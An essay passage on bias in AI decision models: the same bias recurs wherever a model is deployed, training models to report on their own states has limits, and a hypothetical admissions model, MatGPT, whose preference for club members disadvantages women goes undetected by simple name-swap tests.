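Copies of a model repeat the same mistake wherever people use them. An applicant whom one human evaluator treats unfairly may do better with another who has different biases, but an applicant faces the same bias at every employer that uses the same model. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that even a shift of 3 to 5 percentage points could affect tens of thousands of decisions when organizations use such models widely.

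Developers can also train a model to report on itself, which puts them in something like God's position in Kelly's claim about what God could not have done. The experiments with the planted pain state suggest that such training can work very well for a state inside the model. Developers could presumably train MatGPT to report its preference for club members in the same way. But to train it to report when that preference amounts to a bias against women, they would have to give it information about the clubs in each region.

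Rerunning the program with one detail changed has a similar limit. If Hill changed the names on its applications from women's to men's, MatGPT would make the same recommendations, and the university might wrongly conclude that there was no bias. Changing club membership would reveal the rule, but only if somebody thought to try it, and the result would be the same at Lake. To discover the bias, Hill would have to compare the program's recommendations for its own male and female applicants, using a measure of ability that doesn't depend on who had a chance to join a club.
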